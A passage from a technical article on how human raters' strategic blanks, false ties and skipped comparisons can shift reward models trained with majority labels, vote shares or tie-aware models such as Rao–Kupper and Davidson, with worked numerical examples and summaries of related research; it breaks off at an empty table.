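where #(x,y) is the number of raters who prefer x, and n(x,y) is the number whom the developer assigned to the pair, including those who reported a tie or skipped it. Schulze describes similar thresholds for referendums, in which a proposal needs more than a fixed number of votes as well as more votes than the status quo. In a referendum, a proposal that falls short leaves the status quo in place. In training, a pair that falls short adds nothing to the loss, and the model infers the order of the two answers from other comparisons.

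In the example, the 40 votes for C over B are less than half of 100, so the developer discards that pair. The remaining labels are B over A, with 52 votes, and A over C, with 60. A reward model trained on them ranks B first, A second and C third, which is also the honest order. Up to nine blanks leave the label for B over C in place, and ten or more remove it, but no number of blanks can create a label for C over B.

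This protection depends on the developer using a single label for each pair. If the developer instead keeps the vote shares and gives half credit for blanks, nine truncating raters can still put A first, because B over C passes the threshold with 51 votes and the nine blanks reduce B's win share just as before.

Eleven flips give C 51 votes against B, enough for a label. The three labels then form a cycle, with each answer winning once and losing once, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. Minimax with winning votes would still pick B, because 51 is the smallest of the three winning counts, but the labels do not record these counts. The flippers have removed B's advantage without giving A one, and further flips do not change the labels. If the system could produce all three answers, the flippers may be worse off, because training no longer discourages C.

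False ties can also remove a label that a majority supports. In the 20-rater example, the honest labels form a cycle and the scores are equal. If five of the six raters who rank C first falsely report a tie between C and A, the label C over A has only ten votes and is removed. The other two labels then rank A first.

Defensive truncation causes a different loss. In the last row of the burying example, both large groups name only their favourite, and A over B is the only label that passes. A beats C by 46 to 10 and B beats C by 44 to 10, but neither has 51 votes. This doesn't matter in an election, because A still wins, but a reward model has to score C too, and these data would not show that 90 raters put C last.

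The threshold also needs many raters per pair. If only one rater sees a pair, any verdict has the support of more than half. Suppose a developer collects comparisons on many prompts like the one in the example and assigns three raters, drawn at random from the 100, to each pair. A label then needs two of the three votes to pass. When all 48 truncate, a label for C over B passes 35% of the time and a label for B over C only 4%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labels that pass puts A first, 0.09 above C and 0.39 above B. With honest reports, B would come first.

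Adding raters reduces the problem slowly. With 25 raters per pair, A still leads B by about 0.1. With 100, C over B almost never passes, and A's lead over B is still reversed, with B ahead by about 0.6. These figures are calculated from the example and assume the model can give each answer any score, so a trained network could behave differently.

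## Reducing each comparison to one majority label

Developers commonly show the same pair of answers to several raters and train only on the majority preference. They usually leave ties and blanks out of the count, so a majority means more than half of the votes cast. A stricter rule requires more than half of all assigned raters to prefer the same answer.

### One label or every vote

A developer can keep more of the information by entering every vote as its own comparison, or by entering the pair once with the vote share as its label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains why the two methods are nearly equivalent. Let q be the model's predicted probabilities for the possible labels, p the raters' actual distribution, and e the label given by one randomly drawn rater. A training step on the drawn label follows q − e, and a step on the whole distribution follows q − p. The average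 of e is p, so both methods optimise the same objective in expectation. Choosing between them therefore matters less than keeping the vote share instead of only the winner.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes reducing each comparison to a single label as the more common approach, sometimes with extra weight for raters the developer judges more reliable. It adds that training on the distribution of raters' labels preserves valid disagreement and has improved predictions in several settings.

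In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose developers had released only the combined judgements. They set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences and found that raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of these disagreements came from matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, not from mistakes.

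They then trained Bradley–Terry models on the majority labels and on all the individual judgements. For pairs in the first dataset that most raters called a tie, the majority-trained model gave its preferred answer a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 58% for the model trained on every judgement. But the model trained on every judgement was still about as decisive on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where they agreed.

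In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether to reduce judgements to one label depends on what they are for. If raters stand in for the designers, or answer a factual question, one label is usually enough, because disagreement is mostly noise. If they are a sample of a community whose preferences the developer wants to learn, the developer should keep the split, because it is part of what the sample is meant to show. If they have some authority to decide how the system behaves, like a small legislature, majority rule is a natural default but still needs a moral argument. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group, since OpenAI described it as aligned to its own researchers' preferences and screened prospective raters partly by their agreement with those researchers. A rater who withholds judgements in that setting is doing the job badly, whereas one who does so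 in a small legislature is behaving much as voters do.

### Why honesty is best on one pair

Suppose a majority vote decides between B and C, and nothing else depends on the result. A rater who prefers B can change the result only when the other votes are tied or differ by one, and a vote for B can then only move it towards B. Voting for C, marking a tie or leaving the comparison blank therefore never does better than voting for B, however the others vote.

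This argument holds only if the rater cares about no other pair. The 48 raters who rank A first also care whether A finishes above B, and the reward model links the two questions because it scores all three answers on one scale.

| What the 48 do on B against C | Votes | Label | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 60–40 | B over C | B, A, C |
| 20 truncate | 40–40 | none | B, A, C |
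| 21 truncate | 39–40 | C over B | all equal |
| 10 flip | 50–50 | none | B, A, C |
| 11 flip | 49–51 | C over B | all equal |

With 21 truncators, the labels form the same cycle that eleven flips created under the stricter threshold, and the scores are equal again. The 48 raters already vote for A in both of its pairs, so they can change only the label for B against C. A's score can therefore equal B's but never exceed it. With half credit and vote shares instead of majority labels, nine truncators were enough to put A first.

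*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model fitted to one majority label per pair ranks answers by how many majority comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. This rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, unlike the Borda count, which ordinary pooled training follows. In the earlier three-answer example with 60%, 60% and 90% majorities, majority labels would put the first answer on top, whereas pooled training preferred the second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests Condorcet-consistent rules as a defence because they are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, and the table supports that for three answers.

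### How truncators can still gain

A truncator may prefer a three-way tie to a win for B. Honest labels train the system towards B, whereas equal scores leave it producing each answer as often as before. If the truncator values A at 1, B at v and C at 0, and the untrained system produces the three equally often, the tie is worth (1 + v)/3, which beats B whenever v is below one half. The tactic is safer when C is rarer. If the untrained system produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, the tie beats B for any v below about 0.82.

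*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) assumes that a group cares only about the probability of its top choice, which sets v to zero. The draw would then always benefit the group. The paper's proposed training method is not strictly strategyproof either, but it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

The draw also requires equal amounts of data for each pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when majorities form a cycle, the reward model's ranking depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. If it contains only two of the three pairs, the model learns a clear ranking and the system always produces the top answer. A milder imbalance also breaks the draw in the 100-rater example. If A against C carries twice the weight of each other pair, the best fit to the cycle puts A 0.42 above B and 0.84 above C.

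Adding more answers helps the truncators most. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, D, a paraphrase of C that no rater can tell apart from it. With honest labels, B beats the other three and still comes first. If 21 of the 48 name only A, then C and D both beat B by 40 to 39, while A still beats C and D and loses only to B. The best fit now puts A 0.53 above C and D and 1.06 above B, so the truncators get their favourite outright, although only the list of answers has changed. A prompt with nine sampled answers may well include near-copies.

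A trained network links pairs in another way, because it converts each answer into internal features and scores those. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part arises when the features treat different answers as the same. The other arises when the features tell answers apart and so expose a cycle that no set of scores can fit. In a cycle of three answers where each majority is two to one, each score difference would have to be log 2, but the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. Richer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Because answers share features, a label on B against C can also change the scores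 of similar answers to other prompts, so a rater's reason to withhold it may be its effect on those answers.

### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a setting in which raters gain nothing by misreporting, even though one model settles every comparison. They call each prompt with two possible answers a query, z. The vector $\alpha_z$ holds the differences between the two answers' features. Each rater n has a vector $\theta_n$ of weights on those features, so $\alpha_z^\top \theta_n$ measures how much the rater prefers the first answer. A model with parameters θ chooses the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top \theta)$. Its *impact* is the average, over the queries it will meet in use, of

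$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Each entry of this vector measures how far the model's choices lean towards one feature. If the feature is length and the model usually picks the longer answer, the entry is positive, and a rater who dislikes long answers loses welfare. The rater's total welfare, compared with a model that flips a coin, is $\theta_n^\top \psi(\theta)$, so the impact vector contains everything about the model that affects anyone's welfare.

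The next step is to settle each query by a vote. Each rater's vote $s_{z,n}$ is +1 or −1, and a function $f_z$ turns the votes into a decision between −1 and 1. The only real requirement is that an extra vote for a side never moves the decision away from it. Both majority rule and a plain average qualify. Rater n's welfare is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\;\alpha_z^\top\theta_n\right]$$

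This sum has one term per query, and the rater's vote on a query affects only that query's term. As with a single pair, an honest vote makes each term as large as the rater can make it, so voting honestly on every query maximises the sum.

Recording only the direction of a vote removes the gain from exaggeration, because a mild preference already has full weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a rater who scores one answer half a point above another chooses it 62% of the time, and could shift the label frequency further in their favour by always choosing it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy in this way, a rater can always gain by overstating every preference, and gains more by overstating further, so no report is best.

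When $f_z$ is a weighted average of the votes, the result is equivalent to a *random dictatorship*, which draws one rater by lottery and does what that rater would do. A single model can reproduce the expected effects of this lottery, exactly or as closely as desired, without running it, because the model already samples its choices from a probability distribution.

In ordinary RLHF, a model trained on pooled comparisons has, at the best fit, the same impact as sampling a rater for each query and following that rater's choice. If raters always give the same answer to the same query, this amounts to voting separately on each query, so it is strategyproof. If each rater's share of the votes is also the same on every query, it is a random dictatorship.

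This is consistent with the earlier finding that five flips, or nine false ties, let raters put A first in a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare by the model's choices within pairs of answers. If all pairs are equally common and the model can score each answer freely, a rater's welfare by this measure depends on each answer's total win share. A false tie between B and C moves some of B's share to C and leaves A's unchanged, so a rater who ranks A, B, C is slightly worse off. The tie helped earlier because later training turned a tiny lead for A into a system that mostly produced A. Likewise, with majority labels, the 21 truncators only move a win from B to C by the pairwise measure, but they may gain once the system has to write one answer. Developers mostly use reward models to train such systems, so the guarantee does not cover the models' main use.

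Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much total welfare a strategyproof method loses, using real choices from four groups of people. They fitted preferences for each person and compared an equal-weight random dictatorship with the model that maximises total welfare.

| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
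| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Outcomes of trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the majority's and the minority's shares of people, averaged over queries. The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. In theory it has no upper limit, because a rule that ignores how strong preferences are lets many weak ones override a few very strong ones. Under each of the random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the welfare-maximising model, some of the 2,387 annotators in the language-model data would have been better off with coin flips. Nobody in these experiments voted strategically or skipped a query on purpose, so the figures measure the loss from the protection but not its benefit.

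### Whether skipped comparisons break the guarantee

The proofs assume that a fixed set of features captures everyone's preferences, that the mix of queries is the same in training as in use, and that no rater is exactly indifferent on any query. They do not cover ties, but the argument extends easily to them if the developer counts a tie as zero, halfway between the two votes. A false tie then moves the decision away from the side the rater prefers, so it can only hurt the rater by the pairwise measure.

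A rater gains nothing by leaving a comparison blank instead of answering it, if the blank affects only that comparison. Even when the developer divides by the number of raters who answered, answering raises the share of the response the rater prefers, whatever the other raters do.

Skipping a query becomes a problem when it gives the rater more influence over another. Queries can have different weights without harm, but Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that the designer must fix the weights before any reports arrive. Many platforms would break this condition by serving a new comparison whenever a rater skips one. Suppose ten raters vote on two queries, and one rater cares ten times as much about the first. The other nine split 5–4 against this rater on both. If the rater votes once on each, their side gets 50% on both. If they skip the second query and vote twice on the first, their side's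 share rises to 6 out of 11 (55%) on the first and falls to 4 out of 9 (44%) on the second. Because the first query matters ten times as much to them, they gain by skipping. Leaderboard voters use the same tactic when they abstain on pairs without their favourite.

Skipping also changes the mix of training queries. If the developer averages the loss over all recorded votes, a pair that many raters skip has less weight in training than in use, so the equivalence between RLHF and query-by-query voting no longer holds exactly.

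The remaining assumption is that labels are deterministic. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap between ordinary RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive, but the rate depends on the query where a rater is closest to indifferent. Honest raters are also most likely to report ties on close comparisons. When respondents in the kidney data saw the same question twice, they answered differently 6.9% of the time.

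### Panels of three

A panel of 100 raters is unrealistic. With three raters, a single skipped vote can turn a 2–1 majority into a 1–1 split, which leaves the comparison without a label. We can keep the same random panels of three as under the stricter threshold, but have the developer follow the majority of the votes cast and discard even splits.

With honest votes, B beats A on 53% of the panels, and both beat C on 65%. B still comes first, but the labels now vary from panel to panel, and their frequencies keep some of the information about margins that a large panel's majority label discards. The reward model again responds to small changes. Eleven truncators are enough to put A first, whereas it takes 21 to get even a draw when all 100 raters judge every pair. If the developer counts an even split as half a win for each answer, nine are enough, the same number as without majority labels.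 But if all 48 truncate and the developer discards even splits, the tactic backfires and C narrowly comes first.

Rules for cleaning up a panel's votes can give one rater even more power. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons with three to five raters each. Raters used a six-point scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, or reported that neither answer was valid. The team deleted any pair that even one rater marked invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the public data, but the team did not train reward models on them.

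These steps are stricter than a majority vote. Two scores on opposite sides of zero can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. If two of the three kept scores are 1 and the other is −1, or the reverse, their average is a third of a point from zero and rounds to zero. A 2–1 split among the kept scores therefore never produces a training label, so on a three-rater panel one mild dissent removes the comparison. Removing a comparison this way is harder on a larger panel, because the procedure can discard the dissenter's score. But on a panel of any size, a single rater can delete a pair by choosing "neither answer is valid".

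In the 100-rater example, suppose all 48 use that option when comparing B with C, and the developer otherwise takes plain majorities of three. Only about 14% of the panels for that pair contain none of the 48, and 87% of those panels favour C. The reward model then scores A highest, about 0.12 above B. NVIDIA's raters had to write a short justification for each choice, which makes the option more awkward to abuse, and quality checks might catch a rater who used it often.

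### What the margin was worth

Xiao and colleagues report that usually only one person judges each pair in public datasets and in the labelling of leading models, because a second judge would double the cost. They prove that, with such data, the fitted reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first if the recorded labels contain one, and reproduces the ranking if the labels form a consistent one. Every win share is zero or one, so a response's Borda count equals its number of wins. They offer these results as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice even though it does poorly on voting theorists' criteria.

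The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because when only one rater compares a pair, the majority label is that rater's choice, which may not reflect what most raters think. If we draw one rater at random for each pair in the 100-rater example, the three labels make B the winner 31% of the time, A 29% and C 16%, and they form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The fit follows the labels each time, but the labels often misrepresent the preferences of the 100 raters.

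When several raters compare each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend using majority labels, and prove that the fit then satisfies the majority criteria if every rater has a complete ranking. Their proof lets the developer resolve ties arbitrarily, which is harmless for a few honest ties but not when raters choose which pairs to leave tied. The proof also assumes that the model can give each answer any score. They note that when rewards are linear in fixed features, the same loss reproduces the majority ranking if the majorities are consistent, but can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first if the majorities among the other answers form a cycle.

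Majority labels also conflict with preference matching, another aim that Xiao and colleagues propose. If three raters prefer one answer and two prefer another, a preference-matching system would produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Ordinary reward modelling can achieve this whenever one set of scores fits all the vote shares. A majority label records the 60–40 split as 100–0, so the two dissenters no longer affect the result.

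When raters vote honestly in the 100-rater example, the majority labels have no finite best fit. B wins every comparison and A beats C, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, and their final size depends on the penalty on large scores or on when training stops. With vote shares, the 52–48 vote gave B a lead of 0.054 points over A. With majority labels, B's lead would be the same whether the vote was 52–48 or 99–1. If three of the 52 raters who prefer B to A change their minds, that label reverses and A wins every comparison. The order also changes with vote shares, but only from a narrow lead for B to a narrow lead for A.

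Reversals like this can happen without strategic raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who answered most inconsistently, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

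## Discarding ties and blanks, or modelling them as answers

Many developers delete ties and blanks before training. Deletion is easy because the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no input for them, and it looks neutral. The alternative is to model a tie as a third possible outcome, so that ties affect the scores. Statisticians worked out how to do this in the 1960s, and researchers began applying it to language models in 2024.

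### The example with blanks deleted

Suppose all 48 raters who like A best leave B against C blank, and the developer deletes the blanks. Of the 52 judgements left on that pair, 40 are for C and 12 for B. C's share of wins against B rises from 0.40 to 0.77. If every pair counts equally, the win totals are:

$$A: 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08 \qquad B: 0.52 + \tfrac{12}{52} = 0.75 \qquad C: 0.40 + \tfrac{40}{52} = 1.17$$

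C ranks first, so the truncators get the answer they like least. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts C about 0.12 above A, a gap that multiplies C's odds against A by more than 400 when β is 50.

Developers do not usually weight pairs equally, though. The usual loss is an average over all recorded judgements, so B against C, with 52 judgements, counts about half as much as each of the other pairs, which have 100. Matching predicted to observed wins, as before, and writing a, b and c for the three scores, gives:

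$$100\,\sigma(a-b) + 100\,\sigma(a-c) = 108$$
$$100\,\sigma(b-a) + 52\,\sigma(b-c) = 64$$
$$100\,\sigma(c-a) + 52\,\sigma(c-b) = 80$$

With c fixed at 0, the solution is a ≈ 0.003 and b ≈ −0.32, so A and C are nearly level and B is far behind. B falls from first to last under both weightings, but which of the others gains depends on a data-cleaning choice that few people would recognise as part of a voting rule.

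| Raters who leave B against C blank | First if every pair counts equally | First if every judgement counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | B | B |
| 10 to 41 | A | A |
| 42 to 48 | C | A |

Even under the usual loss, full truncation is a poor plan. With β at 50 and a system that initially produces all three answers equally often, training leads to A about 54% of the time and C about 46%. The truncators have given up a near-certain second choice, B, for roughly even odds of their best or worst answer. That is worth it only if they value B less than about half as much as A, counting C as zero.

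The group does much better if some of its members answer honestly. With exactly 32 blanks, B and C have equal scores and A is 0.16 above both, which multiplies A's odds against each by about 3,000. Separate annotators could hardly manage this on purpose, because they would have to know roughly when to stop leaving blanks, but it could happen by accident if only some of them truncate.

### What a deleted blank is worth

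*Tied Pools and Drawn Games (2025)*, a study of tournament scoring, gives a useful way to think about deletion. If two players replay every drawn game until somebody wins, and B beats C in a single game with probability p and draws with probability d, then B eventually wins with probability

$$p + dp + d^2p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-d}$$

Ignoring the draws gives the same number, which for B against C is 0.12/0.52, or 0.23. Deletion treats the 48 blanks as if those raters would have split like the other 52, with about 37 for C and 11 for B, although all 48 prefer B.

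Half credit splits the same blanks 24 to 24. B therefore does better under deletion than under half credit at first, while most of the remaining raters still prefer B, and worse once most prefer C. As a result, putting A first here takes ten truncators under deletion but nine under half credit, and deletion with equally weighted pairs can backfire where half credit does not.

When blanks are deleted, C's share also depends on more than the margin. A 40–12 result with 48 blanks and a 64–36 result with none both have a margin of 28, but C's share is 0.77 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

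Deleting the blanks also breaks the Borda theorem's condition that pairs are drawn uniformly. Win totals are comparable only if the answers have faced the same opponents equally often. After deletion, A has 108 wins from 200 comparisons and C has 80 from 152. C's 152 include fewer comparisons with B, its easier opponent among the remaining raters. A model fitted to these data has to account for how often each pair was compared, so the Borda order is no longer guaranteed.

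Giving each pair equal weight fixes this, but it doesn't correct for which raters answered. Whether a judgement on B against C reaches the data depends on who the rater is, so the 52 who answered are a biased sample of the 100. If raters skipped pairs at random, the remaining shares would be about right on average.

### The case for deleting them

The best evidence for deletion comes from public chatbot comparisons. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of Arena votes, with about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the chatbots' current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved predictions by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms under four rating systems (1.1% for Bradley–Terry),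 even though the test still included draws. Skipping an equal number of randomly chosen updates made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

They also examined which factors were associated with draws, using a language model to rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings made almost no difference.

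The argument for discarding ties is good for a leaderboard but weaker for a reward model. If a rater asks two chatbots for the capital of France, both will probably get it right, and the tie doesn't show which chatbot is better in general. But a reward model scores the answers themselves, which are equally good.

Deletion also stops raters who tie everything from weakening B's lead over A, as they do under half credit.

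### Giving ties their own probability

Two statistical models extend Bradley–Terry to include ties as a third outcome. Rao and Kupper introduced one in 1967 and Davidson introduced the other in 1970, both in papers on taste tests and similar comparisons. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind each in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

Rao and Kupper supposed that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. Suppose a rater's impression of the gap between two answers is the true gap d = r(x) − r(y) plus some noise. The rater reports a win for x if the impression exceeds a threshold α, a win for y if it is below −α, and a tie in between. With ν = e^α, this gives

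$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \nu e^{r(y)}} = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(x \sim y) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

Davidson started from a different principle, that the odds of x winning rather than y should depend only on the two scores and not on how common ties are. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Those requirements lead to

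$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r(x)}e^{r(y)}}}, \qquad P(x \sim y) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r(x)}e^{r(y)}}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r(x)}e^{r(y)}}}$$

In both models, ν controls how common ties are, and ties are most likely when the scores are equal. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal answers tie half the time, which means ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry, with no ties, at ν = 1 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 0 for Davidson.

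If Davidson's model is right, x wins with the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability among raters who pick a winner, so deleting honest ties loses information but doesn't distort the scores. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, deleting them exaggerates the gaps between scores. With ν = 3, a true gap of 0.5 looks like about 0.75.

Half credit errs in the other direction. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, considered raters who follow the Rao–Kupper model but have no tie button, and who choose at random when they see no difference. On average that amounts to half credit. They proved that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit then learns the gap

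$$\hat{d} = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

The correction always has the opposite sign to d, so the model understates every preference. In the same example, it would learn a gap of 0.38 instead of 0.5. The order of the two answers does not change.

### What a false tie can achieve

The loss on a tie under Rao–Kupper is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log \sigma(d-\alpha) - \log \sigma(-d-\alpha) - \log(\nu^2-1)$$

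The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference d is σ(α+d) − σ(α−d). It is zero when the scores are equal. Otherwise, training on a tie moves the scores together, more strongly the further apart they are. Davidson's model has the same effect, but weaker. A false tie on its own can therefore make two answers' scores equal at most, not put the worse answer ahead.

But the 48 raters only need B to lose ground against A, and pulling B towards C does that even if C doesn't beat B.

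The first two terms of the loss are the losses on a win for x and a win for y, and the last is constant if ν is fixed. So when one of the 48 raters reports a tie between B and C, the vote for B still counts in full and C gains a full vote too. Each false tie has a slightly larger effect than under half credit. If the developer estimates ν from the data, seven false ties are enough to put A first, compared with nine under half credit. With ν fixed at 3, it takes eight. When all 48 report ties, the estimated ν is about 1.4, and A finishes 0.09 above C and 0.29 above B.

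The effect of a false tie also gets closer to that of a flipped vote as the model becomes more confident. If the model already scores B two points above C and ν is 3, a tie pulls the scores together about 70% as strongly as a flipped vote, compared with 43% under half credit.

Davidson's model holds no surprises here, because it ranks the answers exactly as half credit does. Setting the slope of its log-likelihood to zero gives, for each answer x,

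$$\sum_{y}\Big[\#(x,y) + \tfrac12 T(x,y)\Big] = \sum_{y} n(x,y)\Big[P(x \succ y) + \tfrac12 P(x \sim y)\Big]$$

where T(x,y) is the number of ties. The left side is the half-credit total. If every pair has the same n, a higher total must go with a higher score, for any ν, so nine false ties put A first here too. At ν = 1 the match is even closer, and the fitted scores are precisely twice the half-credit scores. Anyone who uses Davidson's model in the hope of resisting strategic ties will get half credit's weaknesses along with its virtues.

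Another drawback of both models is that a single ν applies to the whole dataset, so raters who report many ties change the scores inferred from everyone else's judgements. If 60 raters prefer one answer and 40 the other, with no ties, Rao–Kupper gives a gap of 0.41 at ν = 1 and 0.78 at ν = 3. More false ties on some pairs can therefore widen the score gaps on others.

In return, the developer can check a tie model's predictions against the data. Fitted to data that include the 48 false ties, the model predicts that about 16% of judgements on each pair will be ties. The data contain 48% ties on B against C and none on the other two pairs. A developer who compared these figures would see that something was odd about B against C, but not why.

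Neither model has an outcome for a blank, so the developer still has to decide whether a skipped pair means "equal". If the developer decides it doesn't, they delete the blank, and the points above about deletion apply.

### Experiments that train on ties

Most of the experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still defines an implicit reward for each answer. Up to a constant for each prompt, this reward is proportional to the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. A change to the preference model therefore carries over directly between DPO and reward modelling, but DPO results are only indirect evidence about reward models that score answers themselves.

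Chen and colleagues tested translation and summarisation. For Chinese-to-English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a tie, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarisation, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest gap on each prompt as tied, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs.

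Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better answer marked as the winner, worsened results at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. Training with either tie model matched the performance of DPO on clear pairs alone, with less drift. At the lightest regularisation tested, a Rao–Kupper classifier correctly sorted 73% of new translation pairs into wins and ties when the model had been trained with the Rao–Kupper loss, and 60% when it had been trained with DPO on clear pairs only. That DPO model assigned a strong preference to one answer in nearly every tied pair.

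The comparison is a little unfair to simpler methods, because plain DPO had to treat each tie as a win, which half credit would have avoided. With ν = 1, the setting Chen and colleagues used, the Davidson loss is half-credit DPO with a rescaled constant. The results therefore show clearly that forcing a winner onto a near-tie does harm, but they provide less evidence on whether a separate tie probability is needed.

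Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, applied a Rao–Kupper model to Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, defined as pairs whose answers GPT-4 had scored equally. Their method beat DPO on average over six benchmarks at every proportion of ties. The largest gain for Mistral, from 66.2 to 71.0, came with no ties in the data. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the threshold α, which also requires a wider gap on clear wins, rather than from information in the ties.

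They also used human votes from Arena, 17% of which were ties. The tie model reached a test accuracy of 78.5%, against 76.3% for DPO on the same data and 77.5% for DPO on data without ties. The fairest comparison is with DPO on data without ties, because that is what a developer who deletes ties would train, and the tie model beat it by one percentage point. On the GPT-4-scored data, the tie model trained with 20% ties only matched DPO trained without ties, at 76.4%.

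Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties, which they called the main limitation of their work. Instead, they asked two language models to identify ties in an Anthropic dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One model found 847 and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the labeller. Their tie-aware training won more often against DPO as the share of tied pairs rose, but this trend was less clear with ties from the model that found more of them. In a separate test, they used their formula to correct the bias from forced choices, and a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53% to 60%.

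*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on graded judgements such as "slightly better" and "much better", with a learned threshold between neighbouring grades. With three grades and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao–Kupper model. A Llama model trained this way on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data averaged 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 0.802 for the best of three simpler methods. With Mistral as the base model, one of the simpler methods scored higher.

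Their robustness tests come closest to measuring the effect of bad labels. Moving labels by one grade, even all of them, hardly affected the results because the thresholds adjusted. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no harm either. Strategic ties differ from both kinds of error because they fall on particular pairs and always disadvantage the same kind of answer. A single set of thresholds for the whole dataset cannot adjust to that.

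Tie models are also used in video generation. *Reward Lightning (2026)* trains a video reward model on human wins, losses and ties with ν set to 5, which in the Rao–Kupper model means that two equal videos tie two-thirds of the time. Plain Bradley–Terry often gave tied videos clearly different scores, while the tie model kept their scores close. *SoliReward (2025)* adds ties between videos that all meet the required standard, to flatten spikes in the reward that a generator could otherwise exploit. It also warns that wrongly labelling a pair as tied makes the reward model worse at telling good from bad. The warning is about honest mistakes, but a rater who deliberately calls B and C equal does the same damage.

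These experiments all either assume ties are sincere or construct them from close scores. A sincere tie usually marks a pair with a small gap. In the 100-rater example, the false ties fall on a pair that honest raters decide by 60 to 40, and none of these experiments trains on such ties.

### How preference datasets record ties

Some projects prevent ties by giving raters no neutral option. To "reduce sitting-on-the-fence behavior", Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the scale without a zero that HelpSteer3 later adopted. The same raters had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and where the two scores were equal, the panel still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. A tie button might have hidden those preferences, which gives some support for leaving it out.

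Although raters could not choose a tie, some pairs still came out at zero when the developers averaged and rounded the scores, much as they later did for HelpSteer3. The developers deleted these pairs, which made up 22% of the data, along with the 10% on which raters disagreed most. Raters could also skip tasks they felt unable to judge, which partly explains why just under a tenth of the pairs had fewer than three usable judgements.

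The number of near-ties in a dataset may also depend on who collects it. In the larger HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues found that judgements on general, scientific and coding tasks clustered around a clear preference for one side, while multilingual ones clustered around zero. A different vendor supplied the multilingual raters, and the developers suspected that vendors differ in how decisive they train raters to be, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. Deleting the zeros therefore removes a larger share of the multilingual comparisons than of the others.

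Other developers follow a mixture of practices:

| Project | What happens to ties |
|---|---|
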